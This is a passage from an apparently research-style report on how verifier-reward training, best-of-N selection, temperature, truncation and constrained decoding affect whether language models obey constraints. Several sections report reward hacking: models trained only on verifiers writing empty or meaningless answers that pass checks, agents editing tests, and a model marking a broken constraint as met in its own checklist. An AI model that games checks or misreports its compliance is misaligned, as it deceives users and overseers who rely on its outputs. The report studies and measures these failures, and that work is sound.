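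The lower bound may be too strict for some constraints. The reference policy often breaks the constraint, and its answer can then be more natural than any answer that obeys it. Writing without the letter u, for example, requires unusual phrasing, so even an excellent answer could fall below the bound and miss the bonus. This might explain some of the constraint satisfaction that CALIF gives up.

### A stronger KL penalty

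The KL penalty is an existing tool for keeping a model close to its earlier behavior. Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with the verifier reward and seven penalty strengths, from 0 to 0.05. Stronger penalties preserved more quality but prevented the model from learning to follow constraints. At the strongest penalty, β = 0.05, quality was 3.98, the same as before training, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00, or about two more of IFBench's 300 prompts. CALIF reached 28.78 with a quality of 4.01.

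In theory, a KL penalty should prevent a drift toward thin answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that training with the penalty approximates Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. Two answers with the same reward should therefore keep the relative frequencies they had under the reference policy. If thin and full answers that obey the constraint earn the same reward, learning to obey it should not shift the model toward the thin ones.

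The penalty's strength is hard to get right. At β = 0.001, the value Yoon and colleagues normally used, a KL distance of 100 subtracts only 0.1 points, so the model can drift a long way with little penalty. At β = 0.05, the same distance subtracts 5 points, while the verifier reward is at most 1. The penalty also applies to every kind of change, including the changes a model needs to make to obey. CALIF's bounds are more selective because they depend only on how natural the answer is as a reply to the request. CALIF still worked when the researchers removed the KL penalty.

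### Asking a judge whether the request was met

CALIF doesn't need a second model to assess quality. Yoon and colleagues compared it with their bonus for answers that an LLM judge rated above average. The judge was either an earlier version of the model or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B: constraints | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: constraints | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: quality |
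|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.8 | 5.23 | 43.3 | 4.95 |
| Own earlier version | 28.1 | 4.64 | 39.3 | 5.23 |
| Larger judge | 26.9 | 5.43 | 41.0 | 5.32 |

The larger judge produced better-rated answers than CALIF, but CALIF satisfied more constraints. The judges' higher quality ratings are hard to interpret because the training judges used the same rating instructions as the final evaluation. CALIF's score of 29.8 on the Tülu model is close to the 30 that Pyatkin and colleagues reached by combining the verifier with a reward model, although the training setups differed.

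*IFDECORATOR*'s IntentCheck module uses an LLM judge for a narrower question, whether the answer satisfies the instruction with the strict constraints removed. The answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes both this check and the constraint checks, and 0 otherwise. A thin answer therefore gets no reward, whereas CALIF still gives it the verifier reward.

The paper gives an example from a model trained without IntentCheck. The prompt asked whether a restaurant review was positive or negative, and required capital letters, at least two pieces of italic text and fewer than three uses of the letter "y". The model replied "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY".

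To measure such behavior, the researchers wrote *trip wires*, prompts that give a model an easy, recognizable way to cheat. For example, a prompt might request a blog title in double angle brackets and include the word "title" in brackets as an example. A model that copies the example triggers the wire. The results never affect the reward, so training doesn't teach the model to avoid detection.

IntentCheck cut the rate of detected cheating from 14.53% to 7.60%. When the reward came only from scripts, the rate peaked at 65.7% during training. A KL penalty did not prevent the cheating, consistent with Yoon and colleagues' sweep. One model trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval despite a high rate of cheating.

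The trip wires check only for copied placeholders, dummy lists, trivial repetition and copied section markers. They would miss a one-word answer, so the true rate of thin answers could be higher than 7.60%.

The same problem appeared in a Russian-language model that handles 116 million requests a month at the company T-Tech. When Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues trained it on constraints with verifiers alone, it quickly learned to write "minimal, semantically empty completions" (*From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, 2026).

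Their repair was to penalize answers that passed the verifier but got a lower reward score than a stronger model's answers to the same prompt usually did. Because this threshold varies by prompt, it avoids the weakness of Pyatkin and colleagues' fixed threshold of 7. With the repair, constraint training raised the model's score on a Russian version of IFEval from 78.7% to 82.7%. Its score rose from 92.5 to 94.9 on a public chat benchmark but fell from 66.0 to 64.3 on the company's own requests.

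### Was the lower quality the price of obeying?

Yoon and colleagues' judges rated how well an answer met the request, without seeing the constraint. As in the original IF-RLVR experiments, obeying the constraint could therefore unavoidably lower quality to some extent. The negative relationship between the two scores could arise even if no model were cheating.

In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether added constraints make models fail problems they have already solved. They derived five constraints from a model's own correct solution, such as its length or the words it used, then added them to the prompt and asked again. Each model had therefore already written an answer that solved the problem and met the constraints. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 91.4% of the problems the second time, averaged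 over maths, factual questions and code. GPT-4.1 mini solved 76.3% overall and 50.8% of the coding problems.

About half of the loss on maths probably came from changing the prompt rather than from the constraints themselves. Six models solved an average of 89.4% of the maths problems with the constraints added, and 94.6% with a prompt reworded to the same length but without constraints. Telling the models to put the correct solution first made little difference.

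The most useful evidence on verifier training comes from prompts where the model obeyed the constraint both before and after training. Quality on these prompts fell by 1.26 points on average, even though obeying had not required a worse answer. One user asked what a piece of code does and said not to repeat any word more than five times. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B obeyed with a three-sentence explanation rated 7. After verifier-only training, its entire answer was "config", which also obeyed but was rated 1.

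When answers broke the constraint before training and met it afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points. Meeting the constraint could itself account for some of the extra 0.79 points, but most of the decline was probably avoidable.

CALIF's figures were much better, with a gain of 0.01 points where the model had already followed the constraint and a loss of 0.28 where it learned to. The second figure may make CALIF look better than it is, because CALIF taught the models to follow the constraint on fewer prompts than verifier-only training did, and these may have been the prompts where a good answer could most easily meet it.

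### Did the judges just prefer longer answers?

Verifier-only training also made answers shorter, with Qwen3-1.7B's average falling from 485 to 152 tokens. LLM judges often favor longer text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner.

A preference for length cannot explain why the repetitive answers got the lowest ratings of all, though. They averaged 1,677 tokens, more than three times the original length. The judge evidently distinguished between substance and padding. It may still have rated short answers somewhat too low because of their length. A comparison of answers of similar length would show by how much, but Yoon and colleagues don't report one.

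They report results on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, three benchmarks that grade answers against specific criteria for both constraints and content. A model therefore gets credit for obeying the constraints. If obeying them were the only reason for the lower quality, verifier-trained models should do well on these tests.

Models trained only with verifiers mostly did worse than before training. Across five models and nine measures, 14 of 45 scores improved, and six of those improvements came from Qwen3-4B with reasoning. Tülu 3 8B met every constraint on FollowBench in 65.3% of cases before training and 58.9% afterwards. Only ComplexBench's score for format and length improved for four of the five models, and it was the measure closest to what the verifiers had checked in training.

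CALIF improved 40 of the 45 scores. Several of the measures come from the same answers, so this is weaker evidence than 40 independent improvements. Three of the five declines were in ComplexBench's score for usefulness and factual accuracy, each by less than a point. Verifier-only training lowered that score in all five settings, by up to 10.2 points.

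## Choosing the highest-scored of many samples

Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged and returns the highest-scored of N answers to the same prompt. With N = 1, the reward model has no influence. With N = 1,000, the system can return an answer that the language model would write only once in a thousand attempts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) points out that drawing more answers also raises the chance that one of them exploits the reward model. A larger N can raise or lower compliance with the constraint, depending on whether the rare, very high-scoring answers obey it.

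### A contest between two top scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes best-of-N for problems with right and wrong answers. The method returns a right answer only if the highest-scored right answer outscores the highest-scored wrong one. No other answer in the sample affects the result, so extreme scores matter more as N grows.

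They apply their theory to maths and code, not to constraints. But the argument requires only two groups of answers, so we can extend it to answers that obey a constraint and answers that break it. Nobody seems to have tested this extension, and the numbers below are invented.

Suppose the reward scores in each group follow a bell curve. Write μc and σc for the mean and spread (standard deviation) of the compliant answers' scores, and μw and σw for those of the violating answers. The highest of m scores drawn from a bell curve is roughly

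μ + σ√(2 ln m)

The mean adds a fixed amount, while the spread's contribution keeps growing with m. A group with a lower mean but a wider spread will therefore produce the highest score eventually. The means determine whether going from one sample to two helps, and the spreads determine what happens in the long run. This gives four patterns for how often the selected answer complies as N grows:

| | Compliant scores have the wider spread | Violating scores have the wider spread |
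|---|---|---|
| **Compliant scores have the higher mean** | Rises toward 100% | Rises, then falls toward zero |
| **Violating scores have the higher mean** | Falls, then rises toward 100% | Falls toward zero |

A reward model that ignores the constraint probably belongs in the bottom row, because answers that don't follow the constraint can be plainer and fuller. One that detects most violations but misses a few could produce the top-right pattern. Its deductions lower the average score of violating answers, but the violations it misses keep their high scores, which widens the spread. This pattern is the most misleading of the four, because a developer who tests only small values of N will see compliance improve.

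### Where the violating answers catch up

To find where the top-right pattern turns, Yano and colleagues set the two top scores equal and solve for N:

N* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

If compliant answers score one point higher on average, but violating ones have a spread half a point larger, N* is exp(1 / (2 × 0.25)) = e², or about 7. A system that draws 16 answers would be past the crossover. N* is very sensitive to the difference in spread. If the difference were a quarter of a point, N* would be about 3,000.

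The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes scores follow bell curves, and it keeps only the largest term in the approximation for the top score, which is inaccurate when N is small. It also assumes the two groups are equally large, so N* is the same whether 5% or 95% of the answers comply.

In this example, the compliant scores have a mean of 1 and a spread of 1, and the violating scores have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1.5. The table shows how often the highest-scored answer complies, based on an exact calculation.

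| N | If half of all answers comply | If 20% comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 61% | 27% |
| 4 | 64% | 31% |
| 16 | 61% | 29% |
| 64 | 50% | 20% |
| 1,024 | 21% | 5% |

In both columns, compliance peaks close to the N* of 7, but the peak is low. When only 20% of the answers comply, the selected answer violates the constraint most of the time at every N. By 64 samples, the answer the reward model scores highest is no more likely to comply than one picked at random.

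Real scores do not always follow bell curves either. Yano and colleagues tested how well several curves fit the scores for one set of maths answers. For right answers scored by the reward model RAMO, a bell curve passed the test in 47% of cases, while a skewed curve with heavier tails passed in 81%. When N is large, the far end of the curve determines which sample scores highest, so a poor fit there can move the crossover a long way.

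### Experiments with thousands of samples

To test the theory, Yano and colleagues used an existing collection of maths and programming answers, with 10,000 for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. They scored the answers with six reward models and simulated best-of-N 1,000 times for each N.

They report average scores for 18 combinations of a reward model and a set of answers. Right answers had the higher mean score in all 18, and wrong answers had the wider spread in 16. Both conditions held in about 71% of individual cases, and for those the theory predicts that accuracy will rise and then fall.

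Yet overall accuracy was still rising at N = 8,192 for several of the reward models. One likely reason is that many crossovers lie beyond any practical N. Putting the reported averages into the formula gives an N* of about 20 for RAMO on one set of grade-school maths answers. For an 8B Skywork model scoring a weak language model's answers to harder problems, N* is more samples than anyone could draw. These estimates are crude because they use averages across different problems, but they show how widely the crossover can vary.

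There were also large losses that the overall figures don't show. Yano and colleagues separately report the cases of *reward hacking*, where selection by score ended up favoring wrong answers. The table gives accuracy for two reward models, the second of which Malik and colleagues released with RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Cases | 32 samples | 8,192 samples | Up to 8,192, with early stopping |
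|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | All | 33.5% | 39.5% | 39.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward hacking | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | All | 31.5% | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward hacking | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

The reward-hacking rows must show some decline because they are the cases where selection went wrong. The decline is still strikingly large, and a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss it.

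The last column shows the effect of a stopping rule based on N*. After at least 32 samples, a program fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers. If the other curve is wider, the program estimates N* and stops sampling once it has drawn that many answers. The rule saved 28% of the samples with the first reward model and 32% with the second, but it prevented less than half of the loss in the reward-hacking cases. In the invented example, where N* is 7, the rule would stop at 32 samples, well past the peak.

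Developers rarely need the rule for constraints, because a verifier can identify the compliant answers directly, whereas Yano and colleagues have to guess from the scores which answers are right. The guess would also fail if the reward model preferred violations, because the program would mistake the violating answers for the right ones.

Few systems draw thousands of samples. Peng and colleagues drew 32 per prompt, and Malik and colleagues drew 16 in their test of 113 reward models. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) tested 14 scoring methods, one of which used only length, for choosing among 32 answers on five benchmarks, including IFEval. In 30 of the 70 combinations of method and benchmark, picking the highest-scored answer did worse than always returning the same sample number, such as the fifth answer to every question. The study chose the best sample number in hindsight, so this baseline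 benefits from some luck. Even so, a system can generate 32 answers, score them with a reward model, and gain little or nothing.

Choosing among more samples does not always increase reward hacking. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a model chose among candidate actions at each step of a task. A judge examined the 2,300 attempts that passed their final tests and found reward hacking, such as editing the tests, in 17. No best-of-N setting had significantly more reward hacking than its baseline, but with so few cases the study could have detected only a large increase.

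### Filtering before ranking

A system with a verifier can remove the violating answers first and rank only the rest. The contest between the two top scores then disappears, and the system fails only if none of the N answers complies. If 20% of answers comply, the chance that at least one of N does is

1 − 0.8^N

This is 59% for 4 draws and 97% for 16. In the earlier example, choosing by score alone gave 31% and 29%.

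Drawing more samples now makes the system more likely to have a compliant answer to return and gives the reward model more compliant answers to choose from. Sixteen samples contain about three compliant answers on average, and 64 contain about 13. If the scores of compliant answers follow a bell curve, the best of three is about 0.8 standard deviations above their average, and the best of 13 is about 1.7.

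Harder constraints require more samples. For a 95% chance of at least one compliant answer, a system needs 14 samples if 20% of answers comply, 59 if 5% do and 299 if 1% do.

These figures assume that every sample has the same chance of complying. A benchmark score of 20% might come from a model that always complies on a fifth of the prompts and never on the others. Extra samples would not help in that case, so a developer needs to know the compliance rate for each prompt.

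Filtering and then ranking also avoids selecting most thin answers. In the sky example, both C and D ("Because of the air.") pass the verifier, but the reward model scores C 4 points higher, so D would be selected only if no higher-scoring answer passed.

However, the filter depends on the verifier's accuracy, and the verifier's errors matter more as N grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated robots. A model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a scoring program predicted how safe each one was and how much progress it would make. The researchers deliberately added errors to these predictions.

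The system could choose an unsafe movement because the program predicted the violation but gave more weight to the progress, or because the program failed to predict the violation. Filtering prevents only the first kind of mistake. When the researchers kept only movements that the program predicted to be safe and took the one with the most progress, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

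The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a user who bans "light" also objects to "sunlight", but the verifier checks only for "light" as a whole word. Answer B contains "sunlight", passes the check and outscores C. Each additional sample raises the chance that an answer like B appears and gets the highest score.

An imperfect scorer can still reduce violations. Across all 60 of Khattar and colleagues' tasks, without a filter, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 cut the share of runs with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. An error-free scorer cut it to 4.5%.

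### The same trade-off in training

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a setting that works much like N, the penalty's strength β. In symbols, the exact solution that Liu and colleagues give is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r / β)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, π* is the ideal new model, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose the reference policy breaks a constraint in one answer out of five, so the odds of a violation are 1 to 4. If violating answers score one point higher and the penalty weight β is 0.5, training multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4. The odds become about 1.85 to 1, so 65% of answers break the constraint. With β = 1 the share would be 40%, and with β = 0.25 it would be 93%. A weaker penalty has much the same effect here as a larger N.

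The spread of the scores matters in training too. When a group's scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, training multiplies the group's total probability by exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). As β shrinks, the spread term grows faster than the mean term. In the earlier example, where half of the reference policy's answers comply, compliance would peak at 60% when β is 1.25, then fall to 50% at 0.625 and 38% at 0.5, even though the compliant answers have the higher average score throughout. These figures describe the ideal solution to the equation, which real training only approximates.

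A developer can counter this by deducting points for a violation, but the right deduction depends on β. If violating answers score one point higher than compliant ones, reducing violations from one answer in five to one in 100 takes a deduction of about 2.6 points when β is 0.5 and 4.2 points when β is 1. Filtering is equivalent to an infinite deduction, with which the trained model would never break the rule and the compliant answers would share all the probability in proportion to π_ref · exp(r/β).

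### How far best-of-N can go wrong

The first careful measurements of this kind of rise and fall came from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* in 2022. The researchers selected answers with a small reward model and graded them with the larger "gold" model that stood in for human raters. They described the amount of optimization by the KL distance between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, which has an exact formula for best-of-N:

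KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The distance is 0.6 for N = 4, 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. With d for the square root of this distance, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(a − bd)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The term with a is the initial gain, and the term with b is the damage that eventually overtakes it. The team chose this curve using values of N up to 1,000, then confirmed it with a run up to 60,000.

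On this curve, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the KL distance. Because the KL distance grows with the logarithm of N, the score can decline very slowly as N increases. If the peak were at N = 1,000, the gold score would not return to its starting level until N reached about 50 billion. Best-of-N can only choose among answers the model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing the model and can move it much further from the original.

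The gold score rated answers as a whole, so compliance with a constraint may not follow the same slow decline. In the invented example, compliance had returned to its starting level by N = 64.

The same work shows that ordinary noise in the reward score cannot explain a decline in quality. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Each extra point of score then represents, on average, half a point of real quality, so choosing a higher-scored answer still helps, though less than the score suggests. For quality to fall, the errors must be larger or more frequent in some kinds of answer than in others, for example if they vary more among answers that violate the constraint.

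### Penalties for unusual answers

Some remedies make selection less greedy. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) examine regularized best-of-N, which subtracts a penalty from each answer's score before ranking. They cite a finding that best-of-N got worse beyond 16 samples when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, which is about how often real raters disagree.

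In one version, the penalty is the KL distance between always giving that answer and the reference policy. For a single answer, this is just the negative logarithm of its probability, so the system picks the answer with the highest value of

r + β ln π_ref(y | x)

Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so this version also penalizes long answers. Another version subtracts the average difference in meaning between the answer and the other samples, which penalizes outliers.

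Khattar and colleagues tested a softer form of selection in which their robot system chose among the candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to an exponential of the score, as in the formula for the KL penalty. For one type of error, this raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. No single setting worked best for every type of error.

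Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize unfamiliar answers. They train a small network on a language model's typical answers to predict part of the reward model's internal activity. The network's predictions are less accurate for answers unlike those it was trained on, so its error measures how unusual an answer is. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward score.

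They tested the method with a 3B Llama model and up to N = 512 samples per question. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

| Test | Reward score: best N | Reward score: N = 512 | With penalty: best N | With penalty: N = 512 | Penalty only: best N | Penalty only: N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.3% | 80.3% |
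| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, whose training questions supplied the typical answers. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward score and choosing the most familiar answer gave the best results. The results on those tests are therefore due as much to a poor reward model as to a good penalty.

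In one of their examples, the prompt asked the model to solve a word problem about laundry and put the final number after four "#" signs. The answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and methodical, but it got the number wrong and ignored the format. With the penalty, the answer dropped to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the missing format helped make it look unusual.

That worked because the required format was common in typical answers. If the model rarely obeys a constraint, the penalty could push the system toward violations. For example, if a model usually fails when asked to avoid the letter u, an answer without the letter will look unfamiliar and be penalized. A developer could avoid this by running the verifier first and training the small network only on answers that passed, though collecting enough of them would take many samples when the model rarely obeys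 the constraint.

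## Temperature, truncation and blocked words

Best-of-N picks from finished answers. Sampling settings act earlier, each time the language model chooses a token, so they affect which answers best-of-N can choose from.

At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw number called a *logit*. The program running the model divides the logits by the *temperature*, T, and converts the results to probabilities:

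P(token) = e^(logit/T) / (sum of e^(logit/T) over all tokens)

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and a temperature above 1 does the opposite.

### One choice between two words

Suppose only two words fit at some point in an answer. The user forbade one of them, but training has favored it, so it has a logit of 2 and the allowed word has a logit of 0. The forbidden word has a probability of 0.98 at temperature 0.5, 0.88 at 1 and 0.73 at 2. Lowering the temperature makes a violation almost certain, and even a very high temperature only brings its probability close to 0.5.

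If the allowed word has the logit of 2 instead, it gets the higher probability and the banned word the lower one. The table gives the chance of obeying the ban in each case, for an answer with one such choice and for an answer with five.

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden word favored, one choice | 2% | 12% | 27% |
| Forbidden word favored, five choices | almost 0 | 0.002% | 0.1% |
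| Allowed word favored, one choice | 98% | 88% | 73% |
| Allowed word favored, five choices | 91% | 53% | 21% |

A low temperature helps compliance only where complying is already the model's most likely choice. Where using the forbidden word is most likely, a high temperature doesn't help much, because an answer may give the model several chances to use the word, and a single use breaks the rule.

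Many systems also use *truncation*, which removes unlikely tokens before the program draws one. The common *top-p* method keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8, the forbidden word is enough by itself because its probability is 0.88, so top-p discards the allowed word. Every answer that reaches this point will break the rule, however many samples the system draws.

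At temperature 2 the forbidden word has a probability of only 0.73, so top-p keeps both words if the program applies temperature first. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three widely used programs (HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang) do so by default, while llama.cpp truncates first. In llama.cpp's order, top-p would discard the allowed word at any temperature.

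### What higher temperatures do to real models

The two-word example makes high temperatures look better than they are. A real vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense at any given point. If the example included 100,000 such tokens, each with a logit of −15, their combined probability would be 0.4% at temperature 1, 3% at 1.15, 15% at 1.3 and 94% at 2. At temperature 2, the model would rarely choose either the allowed word or the forbidden one.

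Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *XTC*, measured the effect of a small increase on IFEval. They ran Llama 3.3 70B at temperatures 1 and 1.15, and compared the increase with their own method for making text more varied. XTC, short for "exclude top choices", works as follows:

1. A program finds every token with a probability above a threshold, here 10%.
2. If there are at least two, it removes all of them except the least likely, but only some of the time. The "light" setting does this in 25% of cases and the "medium" setting in 50%.
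3. It rescales the remaining probabilities and draws a token.

The table also shows how much each setting increased the share of distinct two-word sequences, a common measure of variety.

| Setting | IFEval | Gain in variety |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 81.2% | – |
| XTC light | 80.8% | 8.0% |
| XTC medium | 79.5% | 13.5% |
| Temperature 1.15 | 72.4% | 14.0% |

The higher temperature lowered the score by 8.8 points, while XTC lowered it by 1.7 for about the same gain in variety. Weidmann and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With 541 prompts, the XTC losses could easily be due to chance, but the 8.8-point loss probably isn't.

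Their explanation is that a model usually assigns more than 90% probability to each token an instruction depends on. No other token can then reach 10%, so XTC does nothing, whereas temperature changes the probabilities at every step.

XTC can have large effects where the model's probability is less concentrated on one word. In the two-word example, both words pass the threshold, so the medium setting would raise compliance from 12% to 56% when training favors the forbidden word and cut it from 88% to 44% when training favors the allowed word. The small loss on IFEval suggests that such cases are rare there, at least for this model.

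Lowering the temperature did not help much in one test where violations were common. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) describes *DriftBench*, in which models receive research briefs with five to eight firm constraints each and then, over several turns, requests to make their proposals more novel or add a component. An LLM judge decided whether the final proposal stretched or broke any constraint. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals did so in 76.3% of runs at temperature 1.0 and 82.9% at 0.7. With 76 runs at each temperature, the confidence intervals overlap, so the rise may be noise.

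Flash-Lite could recall the constraints it violated. For example, one brief excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. The model restated that limit correctly when asked, but it used a limit of 1,000 in its proposals and marked the constraint as met in its own checklist. If a violation like this is the model's most likely output, a lower temperature will only make the model produce it more consistently.

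When the user only said "Continue", violations were less common and fell slightly at the lower temperature, from 27.6% to 23.7%. That fits the two-word example, but the difference is only three runs. When the model had to pause and review the brief under pressure, violations also fell, from 72.4% to 59.2%, which does not fit the example. These results are too noisy to establish how temperature affects whether a model follows constraints in conversation.

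High temperatures can also keep a model from finishing its answer. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Between 0.7 and 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 points on a hard multiple-choice test, while the other seven lost at most 10. More of the six models' responses hit the token limit or never gave an answer in a form the grading program could read, but the models did not state more wrong answers.

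La Rosa tested truncation on four of those six models, and it recovered most of the loss. On six stable models, no truncation method improved on plain sampling at a temperature of 0.7 or 1.0. Most default temperatures lie between 0.6 and 1.0, so La Rosa's results suggest that developers using a stable model would gain little accuracy by changing the truncation method.

The choice of truncation method matters a great deal at higher temperatures. Roush and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the typical number of tokens that top-p kept from 2 to about 90,000, with p = 0.9. A newer rule, *top-nσ*, keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest one. Temperature scales the gaps between logits and their standard deviation by the same factor, so changing it doesn't affect which tokens the rule keeps.

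The difference between top-nσ and top-p shows up in tasks with a required format, such as turning a web page into a table, where fixed rules grade the output. Models scored 29% with top-nσ at temperatures of both 1 and 1.5, but 13% with top-p at 1.5.

### Reasoning models

Lowering the temperature can hurt models that reason before they answer. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that low temperatures increase the risk of a model looping through nearly the same reasoning, and that providers usually suggest temperatures of 0.6 to 1. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), gpt-oss-20b with reasoning solved more engineering problems as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. Without reasoning, most of the models tested did worse as it rose.

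At temperatures above 1, reasoning models seem to have the same trouble as other models. In Roush and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8-27B solved 61% to 64% of coding problems with every truncation method at temperatures up to 1. At 1.3, it solved 51% with top-p and 63% with top-nσ. These tests are only indirect evidence because they don't measure how often a reasoning model obeys a constraint.

Many users cannot change the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes Microsoft's documentation, which lists temperature and top-p as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on Azure. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model says setting them has no effect.

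### Blocking a word as the model writes

*Constrained decoding* enforces a ban more directly. At each step, a program finds the tokens that would break the constraint, sets their probability to zero and rescales the rest. In the two-word example, the allowed word then has a probability of 1 at every temperature.

To enforce a constraint during generation, a program must be able to recognize a violation in unfinished text. It can block a banned word if it covers every sequence of tokens that spells the word. It can enforce a format such as JSON by allowing only characters that could come next in a valid file, and a minimum length by blocking the token that ends the answer until the text is long enough. But no simple program could enforce OpenAI's ban on goblins in Codex, because the ban allows the word where it is relevant.

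Another limit is that users can't always access the settings needed to block words. The documentation quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* also lists *logit bias*, which lets users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, as unsupported for reasoning models. On hosted models, formats are easier to enforce than word bans because several providers offer format enforcement as a built-in feature.

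### How blocking distorts the choice of answer

Blocking guarantees that a finished answer obeys the constraint, but it can favor the wrong answers. Suppose a model can open a response in two ways. It writes opening A 90% of the time, but only 10% of its continuations obey the constraint. It writes opening B 10% of the time, and 90% of those continuations obey it.

| | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
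| Probability of the opening | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of continuations that obey | 10% | 90% |
| Probability of opening this way and obeying | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Share of the model's obedient answers | 50% | 50% |
| Share with step-by-step blocking | 90% | 10% |

The model's answers that obey the constraint are split evenly between the two openings. A system could reproduce that split by generating whole answers and discarding those that break the constraint, but it would need five or six attempts on average for each answer it kept. Step-by-step blocking needs only one attempt, but it never blocks opening A, because A can still lead to an allowed answer. It therefore picks A 90% of the time, then forces the model into continuations that it would rarely have generated otherwise.

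For example, a model explaining the sky might generate "Air scatters each ray of" when the word "light" is blocked. It can continue with "sunshine", which preserves the meaning, or with "hope", which completes a common phrase but makes the sentence wrong. A human writer would go back and rephrase the sentence, but standard sampling doesn't revise words it has already generated.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give the correct target for such sampling. In this report's notation it is

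p(y | x, c) ∝ p(y | x) × 1[y obeys c]

where the last factor is 1 if the answer obeys the constraint and 0 if it does not. This is Bayes' rule as Yoon and colleagues used it, with a verifier supplying the first term, and it keeps the relative probabilities of obedient answers.

Blocking instead gives each obedient answer the probability

p(y | x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where Z_t is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. The product differs from one answer to another, and an answer gets the biggest boost when the program had to block nearly everything the model wanted to write.

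Li, Li and colleagues (2025) give a programming example in *AdapTrack*. A model has to call a function that computes the rank of a matrix. Its first choice, `matrix_rank`, has a probability of 57.44%, but the installed version of the software no longer includes that function. Its second choice, `linalg.matrix_rank`, is correct and has a probability of 19.21%, while `matrix_power`, which does something else, has 0.20%.

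With blocking, the model still usually starts with "matrix_", which is allowed because `matrix_power` starts the same way. The program then blocks "rank", which had 99.59% of the probability at that point, and the model writes "power". The probability of `matrix_power` rises from 0.20% to 57.70%, while that of the correct function rises only from 19.21% to 20.12%.

Even here, the correct answer became slightly more likely. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with the same prompt and preceding reasoning, blocking can never lower the probability of a correct answer that obeys the constraint. Blocking divides the probability of any legal answer by the product of the Z_t, and no Z_t can be greater than 1.

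The proof shows that blocking is at least as good as letting the model write freely and counting every violation as a failure. This is compatible with the distortion, because blocking can still be much worse than sampling correctly from the model's answers that follow the rule. The proof also doesn't cover a user who would accept a good answer that breaks the rule. If `matrix_rank` had only been discouraged, letting the model write freely would have been more useful than blocking, which gave a 58% chance of `matrix_power`.

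### Going back to an earlier choice

AdapTrack corrects the distortion by letting the program revise tokens that the model has already written. It works as follows:

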